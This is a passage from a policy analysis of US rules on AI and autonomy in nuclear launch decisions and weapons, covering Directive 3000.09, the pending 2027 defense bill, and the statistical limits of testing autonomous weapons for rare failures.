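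Section 1638 remains in force, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum and the order requires agencies to follow the law. The launch procedures still require a president to order a launch and crews to carry it out. The order also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being open to monitoring and to "corrective action as needed". An automatic launch should be hard to justify under that standard, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile.

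None of this would stop a president determined to automate. Section 1638 is too weak, the executive branch sets the launch procedures itself, and the president could change the order or interpret it loosely. Such a president would still need years of engineering, money from Congress and the cooperation of Strategic Command, which are probably larger obstacles than the written promises.

### The clause before Congress

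The Senate Armed Services Committee advanced a firmer rule in 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and that the new draft largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the ban into the bill's base text. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the committee sent the whole defense bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

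The bill stalled in the Senate, which on July 23 withdrew a motion to begin considering it (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing a bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

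The two chambers also started from different positions. Basumallik and colleagues found that the House committee's text would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force, while the Senate's text set out much more detailed rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft had not strengthened requirements for human control. Negotiators can keep, weaken or drop a clause that appears in only one chamber's bill.

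Even if the nuclear clause passed, a president could approve an automatic response in advance, as in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, and a government lawyer could argue that the president had made the decision and the machine had only carried it out. The framework that Trump rescinded left less room for this argument because it required a person to be involved in both making and executing the decision.

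The committee also left out a related ban. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill that, according to the Arms Control Association, would also have barred AI from nuclear targeting. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* quotes her as wanting "clear rules of the road that keep humans in charge". The text published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) lists any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications among the high-consequence uses that call for special attention.

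Targeting shapes the launch decision because a president with six minutes chooses from a prepared list, so whoever draws up the list has already settled most of what can happen. If software chose the targets and estimated the deaths, a president might pick an option whose consequences nobody had properly examined. A complete ban on AI in targeting is open to reasonable objections, since planners have long used computers to match weapons to targets and the legal definition of AI is broad enough to cover some fairly ordinary software. Requiring a person to check and approve each target plan would deal with most of the danger, although automation bias could weaken that check too.

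### The United Nations and Russia

Other governments have tried to turn the promises of a few nuclear powers into a general rule. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The resolution was not binding, and although more than 100 countries supported it, the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes show that the two countries with the largest arsenals did not want the General Assembly to tell them how to control their weapons. The votes do not show that either country plans to automate a launch, and Congress had written human action into US nuclear policy less than a year earlier.

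Russia took no part in the 2022 pledge or the statement by Biden and Xi. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, it has maintained that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. That position would let Russia count Perimeter as being under human control because General Staff officers switch it on and a small crew staffs the bunker. The same position would also allow much more automation.

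The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers another route, and the three Western powers addressed their 2022 pledge to its review conference. That conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to wording about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied. Because review conferences work by consensus, the one scheduled for New York in spring 2026 could not commit Russia or the United States to anything on AI that either rejected.

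### Why nobody can check

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as silos, bombers and submarines. A promise of human control is harder to verify because it concerns software, which is hard to inspect in any weapon, and what a few officers would do in an emergency. Anything an inspector learned about a system could also help an enemy disable it.

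Inspections might not settle the matter either. If Perimeter was on for only ten days in 40 years, 50 surprise inspections spread at random over those years would have had about a 3 percent chance of catching it on. Those ten days would also have come in a severe crisis, when no government would let inspectors in. Even an inspector who arrived on one of those days would have found a crew at its post, but could not have learned whether it would use its own judgment or follow the checklist.

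The wording of pledges is also a problem. A ban on AI might not cover a system like Perimeter, whose logic was fairly simple. A ban on any launch without human control would cover it, but only if states agreed on what counts as control. "Human in the loop" could mean a president who has studied the evidence or a lieutenant who presses a key when a light comes on.

Pledges might still help if they reassured a rival, which is what states need in an assurance game. But in the earlier table, a state that secretly delegates gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival also delegates. It therefore wants its rival to believe that both will hold back, and would make the same promise as an honest state. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. But when the economist Gary Charness tested it in a laboratory ten years later, messages often did help players cooperate.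 His subjects played for small sums, and a defense ministry would presumably be harder to convince.

A promise is more credible when breaking it would be hard to hide. If a state publishes its rule, passes it into law, trains launch crews to follow it and pays for equipment that needs a person to work, then a secret change would involve hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. By that measure, Section 1638 is a more credible commitment than the sentence agreed in Lima, and the rescinded framework was more credible than either, because it gave American officials a specific rule and no way to waive it.

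## What does US Directive 3000.09 require of autonomous weapons?

Outside nuclear command, the main American rule on machines that use force is an internal Pentagon policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the latest public version (Department of Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that choose their own targets, though many people take the directive for a ban. The directive sets conditions for designing and testing such weapons and names the officials who must approve them. If the American military refuses to let machines escalate a conflict, one would expect to find that refusal in this directive.

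### Judgment over the use of force

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that called it "a flexible term", because the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. The research service adds that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a captain who switches on a ship's automatic defenses has exercised judgment over every shot they fire.

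The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive gives no figures for time or area, so letting a drone search a hundred square miles for three hours would meet this requirement if that was what the commander intended. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.

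The directive also accepts some mistakes. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, since no weapon is free of error, but it leaves officials to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

### Where the classes divide

Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may track and rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that people can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

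The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters most, because a purely semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review. That line depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla counts, but a model of tank does not, however precisely the software recognizes it.

Just Security describes a case the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 25 miles an hour, each tank could be anywhere in a circle of more than 200 square miles. If the swarm searches that circle, it may find tanks that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the operator's original choice of target covers them.

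Homing missiles that find their target only after launch raise the same problem. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. A missile's classification therefore depends partly on how its crew uses it. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile might have qualified when a ship fired it across empty ocean, but its status would have been less clear in a busy shipping lane.

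### Two reviews

An autonomous weapon that does not fit an exemption needs approval before formal development, when a program moves from trying out technology to engineering a product, and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and staff officers supports these officials.

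At the development stage, the three officials mostly check plans. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, respects the limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the fielding stage, they require results, including those from tests under realistic conditions against an enemy's likely countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

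The reviews give the skeptics some support. The approvers are presidential appointees and the country's second-highest-ranking officer. None of them would use the weapon in battle, and any one can block it. A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Combatant commanders, who run American operations around the world, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways the exemptions don't cover, even if doing so only requires changing a setting.

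The directive's list of changes that require a new review does not include a change in the number of weapons. If one flight in 1,000 ended in an attack on the wrong target, a hypothetical rate, a unit launching ten drones would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one such attack. A unit launching 2,000 of the same drones would have about an 86 percent chance and should expect two such attacks on average. This calculation leaves out mistakes that all the drones might make together. Officials might treat such an increase as a new mission, but the directive does not require them to.

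### Four exemptions and a waiver

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft, vehicles or bases against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, and that fire only at materiel
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against materiel
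- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers

Exempt weapons must still meet the human judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. Officials are also supposed to record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

Under paragraph 4.2, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials who conduct them requests it. The directive does not define urgency or say when a waiver ends. The waiver covers only the senior reviews. The armed services must still test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and design it for human judgment, but no senior official has to verify that they did.

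### What changed from 2012

The 2023 revision was mostly a clarification. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) quotes Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, as saying that one aim was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of the policy. He told reporters that the approval requirements had not changed. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, the working group and a set of ethical principles for AI, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, agreed that the revision did not radically change the original.

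The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered crewed ships, vehicles and bases, and the revision extended it to the defense of uncrewed craft. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator", while the new one refers only to an "operator". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not seem to let one machine supervise another.

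### Three weapons on the flow chart

The flow chart has a few yes-or-no questions, and a weapon can skip the senior review if the answer to any of them is yes. The table applies the chart to three weapons, assuming that nobody has approved any of them before.

| Question | Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision | Homing missile fired at a formation the operator chose | Drone that attacks any tank of a given model |
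|---|---|---|---|
| Already approved, or only ever semi-autonomous? | No | Yes: exempt | No |
| Supervised defense of people on a ship, vehicle or base against fast or massed attack? | Yes: exempt | | No |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed craft? | | | No |
| Only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | | | No: senior review |

A ship's gun that fires without a person approving each shot is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The directive exempts it from review because it defends people on a ship and fires at objects rather than people. A homing missile may be far more destructive, but it isn't autonomous under the definition if a person chose its target.

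The drone needs both reviews even if an operator watches it throughout and can call it off, because the directive exempts supervised weapons only if they are defensive. An army might want to send hundreds of such drones at an enemy tank column, so the review applies to a militarily important weapon. LOCAAS, the munition that Pentagon leaders declined to field, would have needed review for the same reason. The directive does not cover mines, so the CAPTOR mine would not have needed review.

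The directive uses the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, whose definition of "materiel" seems to include aircraft and ships with people aboard. A supervised defensive weapon that shoots down a crewed plane would then be exempt, although few acts are more likely to start a war.

### Where escalation falls through

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It does not mention escalation. An unintended engagement could escalate a conflict, as when a drone strikes a neutral country's convoy by mistake, but a weapon that hits its intended target can also start a war. On the frigate in the disputed strait, the software fired at approaching drones, as its designers had built it to do. If it classified them correctly, the Pentagon's definition would not count that as an unintended engagement, even if the neighboring state answers with missiles.

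Reviewers could still consider escalation, though the directive does not require it, because testing and safety measures have to match "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which could include war. Reviewers also approve a type of weapon, usually years before a crisis. Rules of engagement determine whether a ship may switch its weapon on near a rival's coast. The directive requires people to follow those rules but does not set them.

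The directive's exemptions and exclusions cover many of the areas where a flash war seems most plausible. Supervised defensive weapons, which react fastest, need no senior review. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, and it exempts autonomous jammers from senior review if they use no lethal or kinetic force. Work singled out these two fields, cyber and electronic warfare, as fast enough to delegate. Other policies do govern cyber operations. But a program that jams an early-warning radar could look like the start of an attack, as the Norwegian rocket did to Russian crews in 1995, and the directive does not require any reviewer to consider that risk.

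The directive also doesn't apply to software that only advises people, because such software is not a weapon. It would not have covered the analyst's use of AI that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026. Just Security expects this gap to grow as companies sell AI agents that plan operations and recommend actions to commanders, because autonomy may then be mainly in the network that connects the weapons.

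Exempting defensive weapons makes sense because their targets are usually missiles, and a crew that has to wait for approval may die. The exemption is also limited to operator-supervised weapons, which must let people intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If four seconds are too few for the frigate's officer to do that, a strict reader could argue that the ship's system isn't operator-supervised and needs the full review. The directive sets no minimum time, so the outcome would depend on how officials read it.

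Orbiting interceptors like those planned for Golden Dome are harder to classify. The exemption covers "local defense" of installations and platforms with people in or aboard them, and defending a whole country from space is hard to describe as local. An automatic interceptor in orbit would therefore seem to need senior review, unless officials argued that it was defending particular bases.

### Does anyone have to be in the loop?

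In June 2026 a Pentagon official described the policy in stronger terms, saying that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive does not require a person to approve each specific action an autonomous weapon takes. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it, and a weapon that could not act without such approval would not be autonomous by its definition. Such a requirement would also conflict with how warships use their automatic modes.

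The official may have meant something looser that would be accurate, for example that a person always decides to activate the weapon and remains responsible for it. In the same statement, the official put responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", which is consistent with the directive. But most people who hear that a human is always in the loop will picture someone approving each attack, and the Pentagon has not committed itself to that.

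### Flexible or empty?

The best argument for leaving the standard undefined is that no single definition would fit every weapon it covers. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable a ship's defenses against a salvo of missiles, but a rule loose enough for those defenses would be far too loose for a drone hunting vehicles in a city. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate for this kind of reason. Technology also changes faster than policy. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a new AI policy can be outdated in six months, and Horowitz said he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 text to be adaptable.

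Critics answer that an undefined standard can't restrain much, especially when the same department writes it, interprets it and decides whether it has complied. An official who wants a weapon can call almost any level of judgment appropriate. No outside body hears appeals, and there is no published case of a weapon failing to meet the standard.

Though vague, the standard does rule out some weapons. A drone that chose its own search area, ignored its time limit or gave operators no way to switch it off would plainly break the rules. So would a weapon whose builders could not correct its behavior. But the directive doesn't restrain a well-tested weapon that does what its commander wants in a place where it would be unwise to fire. The danger of escalation comes mostly from such uses, so the vagueness matters more for escalation than for accidents.

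### What the public knows about the reviews

Very little is public about how the process has worked. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that the military had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

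This silence has several possible explanations. Program managers may avoid the reviews by keeping a person in charge of target selection, which the skeptics would welcome. Reviewers may also have approved weapons in secret, or rejected some. Rejections would be the most interesting evidence about military reluctance, but also the least likely to become public.

Congress has required more reporting over time. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that under Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's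 expected length. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

Because Section 1061 requires notice to Congress, a waiver is harder to hide and presumably a little harder to grant. The section does not let Congress block a waiver, though, and the notice could arrive after a flash war had ended, as could a report under the War Powers Resolution.

### The overdue rewrite

These provisions may soon change. In NSPM-11, his order of June 5, 2026, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version that it has not released. If it did issue one, it should have notified the committees, because the fiscal 2024 requirement still applies.

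The order describes the new text only in general terms. It calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is closer to the idea of escalation authority than anything in the 2023 text. A machine that fired where no officer had the right to order fire would not respect the chain of command. But the White House also wanted the update to match the rest of the order, including its push for speed, and an official focused on speed might well see two rounds of senior review as a needless barrier.

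Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if it rewrote the rules so fast (Gallego, 2026). One of his concerns is close to Scharre's concept of behavioral hacking. An adversary might provoke a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk and requested answers by June 26. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

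Horowitz, the former official who knows the directive best, was calmer, telling NOTUS that a revision did not worry him much because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He was using the skeptics' fourth premise as a reason not to depend too heavily on the directive's wording. He still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organization that will want many more such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth's planners aim to have the new command running by October 1, 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The command is also meant to have some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the services, defense agencies and Special Operations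 Command responsible for submitting weapons for review. Unless a rewrite of the directive added the new command to that list, it would be unclear who must submit the weapons the command buys.

### What the Senate would put into law

The directive is easy to change because the deputy secretary who approves it answers to the president. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would write much of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would codify the existing reviews and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control when it fails, and that the weapon record what it selected and why. At the same time, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

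Some of this comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), whose wording shows how hard the standard is to define. Its design requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design", which again leaves "appropriate" undefined. A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to fly without a radio link.

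Kelly's bill also leaves open the main gaps related to escalation. It covers only kinetic force, not cyber operations or jamming, and it expressly protects autonomous interceptors whose design retains human supervision. Like the directive, it does not mention escalation.

For this question, the most useful part of Kelly's version may be its repository of incidents, modeled on the systems airlines use to report near misses. The committee's draft includes a repository too. Kelly's version would require the armed services to report every case in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if the weapon never fired. These records would show how often such weapons behave in ways their users don't expect, which no public data now show.

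The Senate has not yet taken up the bill. A motion to end debate on doing so failed on July 14, when it got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If the draft becomes law, the Pentagon's operational test office will have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against a thinking enemy. The Pentagon recently proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

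## Can testing screen out machines that behave unpredictably?

Most officers surely want reliable weapons, as the skeptics' fourth premise assumes. But that wish restrains an armed force only if the force can tell which weapons are reliable, and it learns this mainly by testing them.

### How the United States tests a weapon

Engineers start with developmental testing, while they can still change the design. They check whether each part, and then the whole weapon, meets its specifications, such as whether a seeker can pick out a tank at four miles. In operational testing, which mostly comes later, ordinary troops use the weapon against a mock enemy. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

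Congress created an independent office to oversee operational testing in 1983. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, attributes the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun in 1985 after further poor results.

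The president appoints the head of the office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), with the Senate's consent. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns straight to the defense secretary. For major programs (a category based mostly on cost), the U.S. Code forbids full-rate production until the operational tests are over and Congress has received the director's report. The report must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is fit for combat. The manufacturer's employees generally may not take part in the tests, and computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

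### What the law lets through

The law requires a report but does not require the weapon to pass. Defense Daily reported that the test office found serious shortcomings in the F-35 fighter a month before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had already delivered about 1,000 of the aircraft, all classed as low-rate production. The law also allows the Pentagon to put a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, as long as the director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. The restriction on full-rate production now also covers missile defenses, which the United States began fielding in 2004 before it had finished testing them.

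Many drones presumably cost too little to count as major programs, and faster purchasing routes loosen the rules further. The main route, the middle tier of acquisition, lets an armed service skip many of the usual steps to build a prototype or field a weapon within about five years. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programs. As of February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110.

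The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a concern that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the finding. Each service has its own testers, so a program that the test office does not oversee may still go through operational tests, but nobody outside the service has to judge whether those tests were good enough.

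The testers who remain involved do find problems and report them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated only four of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess that year as fully effective, compared with about half (89 of 167) over the previous nine years. It rated three of 13 systems operationally suitable, a standard that includes reliability, availability and safety. Eleven systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse.

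The office, however, did not have enough data from early testing for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system evaluations. It considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases. Testing fell short partly because services had fielded systems early without operational tests.

### What a clean record proves

Even a weapon that never fails a test may fail too often in service. Suppose a weapon makes an unintended engagement with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

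(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a machine completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Over 10,000 engagements in a war, that could mean 100 attacks on the wrong target. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean trials, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

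The bound is only the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results. The true rate may be far lower, and engineers usually have other reasons for confidence, such as knowing how the weapon works. But testing alone can't rule out rare failures. The table gives the chance that testers see a fault at least once.

| How often the fault occurs | 30 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
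| 1 in 10 | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

Testing can screen out frequent failures, such as a gun that jams once in ten bursts, but a targeting program that mistakes an airliner for a bomber once in 100,000 tracks will almost certainly pass.

For decisions that could start a war, the tolerable error rate is very low. In the earlier example of a ship on a quiet patrol, automatic fire was worthwhile only if the machine fired wrongly less than once in a million nights. To demonstrate that by testing alone, the navy would need about three million nights without a wrongful firing, which would take one ship more than 8,000 years.

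Lieutenants don't go through 300,000 firefights either, but commanders trust them partly because they know roughly how people think and what tends to confuse them. Commanders can therefore guess how a lieutenant will behave in a situation that no exercise covered. They have much less basis for guessing what a trained model will do.

Simulation can supply the missing trials cheaply, but only if it is accurate. A million runs without a failure put a tight bound on the failure rate inside the simulator, but they can't expose a hazard that its programmers left out. DOT&E accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and wants more simulation, checked rigorously against physical tests.

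### Why AI is harder to test

AI makes every part of this problem worse, starting with the number of situations testers have to consider. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and threats. This is plausible, since 30 factors with two settings each give more than a billion combinations.

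Testers can run fewer trials if they choose them carefully. Eight well-chosen trials are enough to include every pairing of settings among those 30 factors, so they would expose a fault that always appears when, say, fog and a low sun coincide. But they could easily miss a fault that appears only when five conditions coincide.

Engineers can also use physics to predict how an ordinary missile will perform in conditions they haven't tested. If it flies well at 10,000 feet and at 20,000, it will probably fly well at 15,000. According to the guidebook, machine learning components may have no such underlying model to predict their output, so a good result in one set of conditions is weaker evidence of how they will perform in similar ones.

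Some of those conditions will be missing from the training data because nobody expected to use the weapon there. Troops often use weapons in ways their designers did not plan. American crews, for example, used a laser-guided bomb against moving vehicles, though it was built for fixed targets such as buildings. With a crewed weapon, people notice the mismatch and adjust. The guidebook's example of an autonomous equivalent is a vehicle designed for American roads that has to drive in Britain, on the other side of the road.

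The software also changes. Retraining a model can produce a different one even when the data is the same, because the training process involves chance, so 300 clean trials of the old version do not automatically count for the new one. A few systems may keep learning after they enter service, and the guidebook calls test results for such systems only "a snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid anything brown. It also warns that a system that spends most of its time in common situations can forget its training for rare but important ones. A ship's defense system that kept learning through years of quiet patrols might therefore be least reliable when a crisis begins.

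The test office has written rules for some of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a set of test data hidden from the developers and to include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when the system is used outside the conditions it was built for. This last requirement is close to Scharre's standard for human control.

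But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to generative AI, "other advanced types of AI" or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The plan is to add these when test procedures mature. The manual therefore would not cover a drone swarm that learned its tactics by trial and error, or a language model that recommends targets. The guidebook would not cover the language model either, because it leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. The law may still require operational tests of such systems, but neither document explains how to do them.

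Engineers have one good answer to the statistical problem, which is to avoid relying on the complicated software for safety. In a method called runtime assurance, a simple program monitors the complicated one and takes over if the complicated one breaks a set limit. Engineers may not be able to predict what a neural network will do, but they can sometimes prove mathematically that the monitor will block any shot outside a given area. The method works well for limits that a sensor can measure, such as position, speed or time, but no sensor can measure whether a shot would start a war.

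### The opponent missing from the range

The 3/*n* rule is even less reliable against an adversary, because it assumes that the trials resemble the weapon's later use. Suppose a weapon misreads one situation in 100,000. Random testing will almost never reveal this, but an enemy who discovers it can create that situation repeatedly. Testers can hire people to look for such weaknesses, and the manual requires attempts to fool the AI or corrupt its data. These attempts are worth making, but if a hired attacker finds nothing in a month, a hostile government might still find something in five years.

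The enemy's equipment is also hard to reproduce. DOT&E's annual report lists what American ranges lack, including a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, even though navies have used these submarines for more than a century. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for operational testing of recent Navy electronic warfare programs. The office warns that rivals now develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build reliable models of them. A rival's targeting software would be even harder to copy because satellites can't photograph it.

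The danger of a flash war comes from how two such systems would react to each other. Suppose a ship's defense system turns on its targeting radar whenever a drone comes within ten miles. The other side's drone is programmed to treat a targeting radar as a threat and dive toward it to jam it. The ship's system treats a dive toward the ship as an attack and fires.

Each navy could have tested its own system thousands of times without trouble. The ship's testers used target drones that kept flying straight when the radar came on, and the drone's testers used radars with no guns attached. The problem arises only when the two systems meet, so neither team missed a fault in its own system, but neither had tested it against the real opponent.

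The legal definition of operational testing also makes screening harder. Testers have to create realistic combat conditions, but a flash war would begin before combat, among aircraft and ships that may or may not be hostile. On a test range, somebody knows which drones represent the enemy, and a system that shoots them all down scores well. The frigate in the disputed strait might have scored very well. To test whether it would hold its fire when it should, the Navy would need scenarios in which shooting is legal and accurate but unwise, and somebody would have to decide the right answer in advance. The Navy could run such tests, and they would probably be worth doing, but the legal standard of effectiveness and suitability in combat does not require them.

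### A smaller test office

The Pentagon cut back the office that oversees weapons testing while autonomous weapons were making that testing harder. Hegseth gave the official reasons in a May 27, 2025, Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. A review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

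According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Some posts seem to have been restored. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the group for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 posts to three within a month, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the Pentagon canceled some and merged others.

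GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which matters here because jamming is a main reason to want autonomous weapons. For about two months, the staff also lost access to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses had managed for them. They told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

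The Pentagon's argument about speed has some merit. According to the Warren letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the department's test policies lagged behind leading practices, such as involving testers early. One large test near the end of a program suits a ship better than software that changes every month. But early and repeated testing takes more of the testers' time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes former senior defense officials who thought the cut might speed up fielding but reduce independent oversight.

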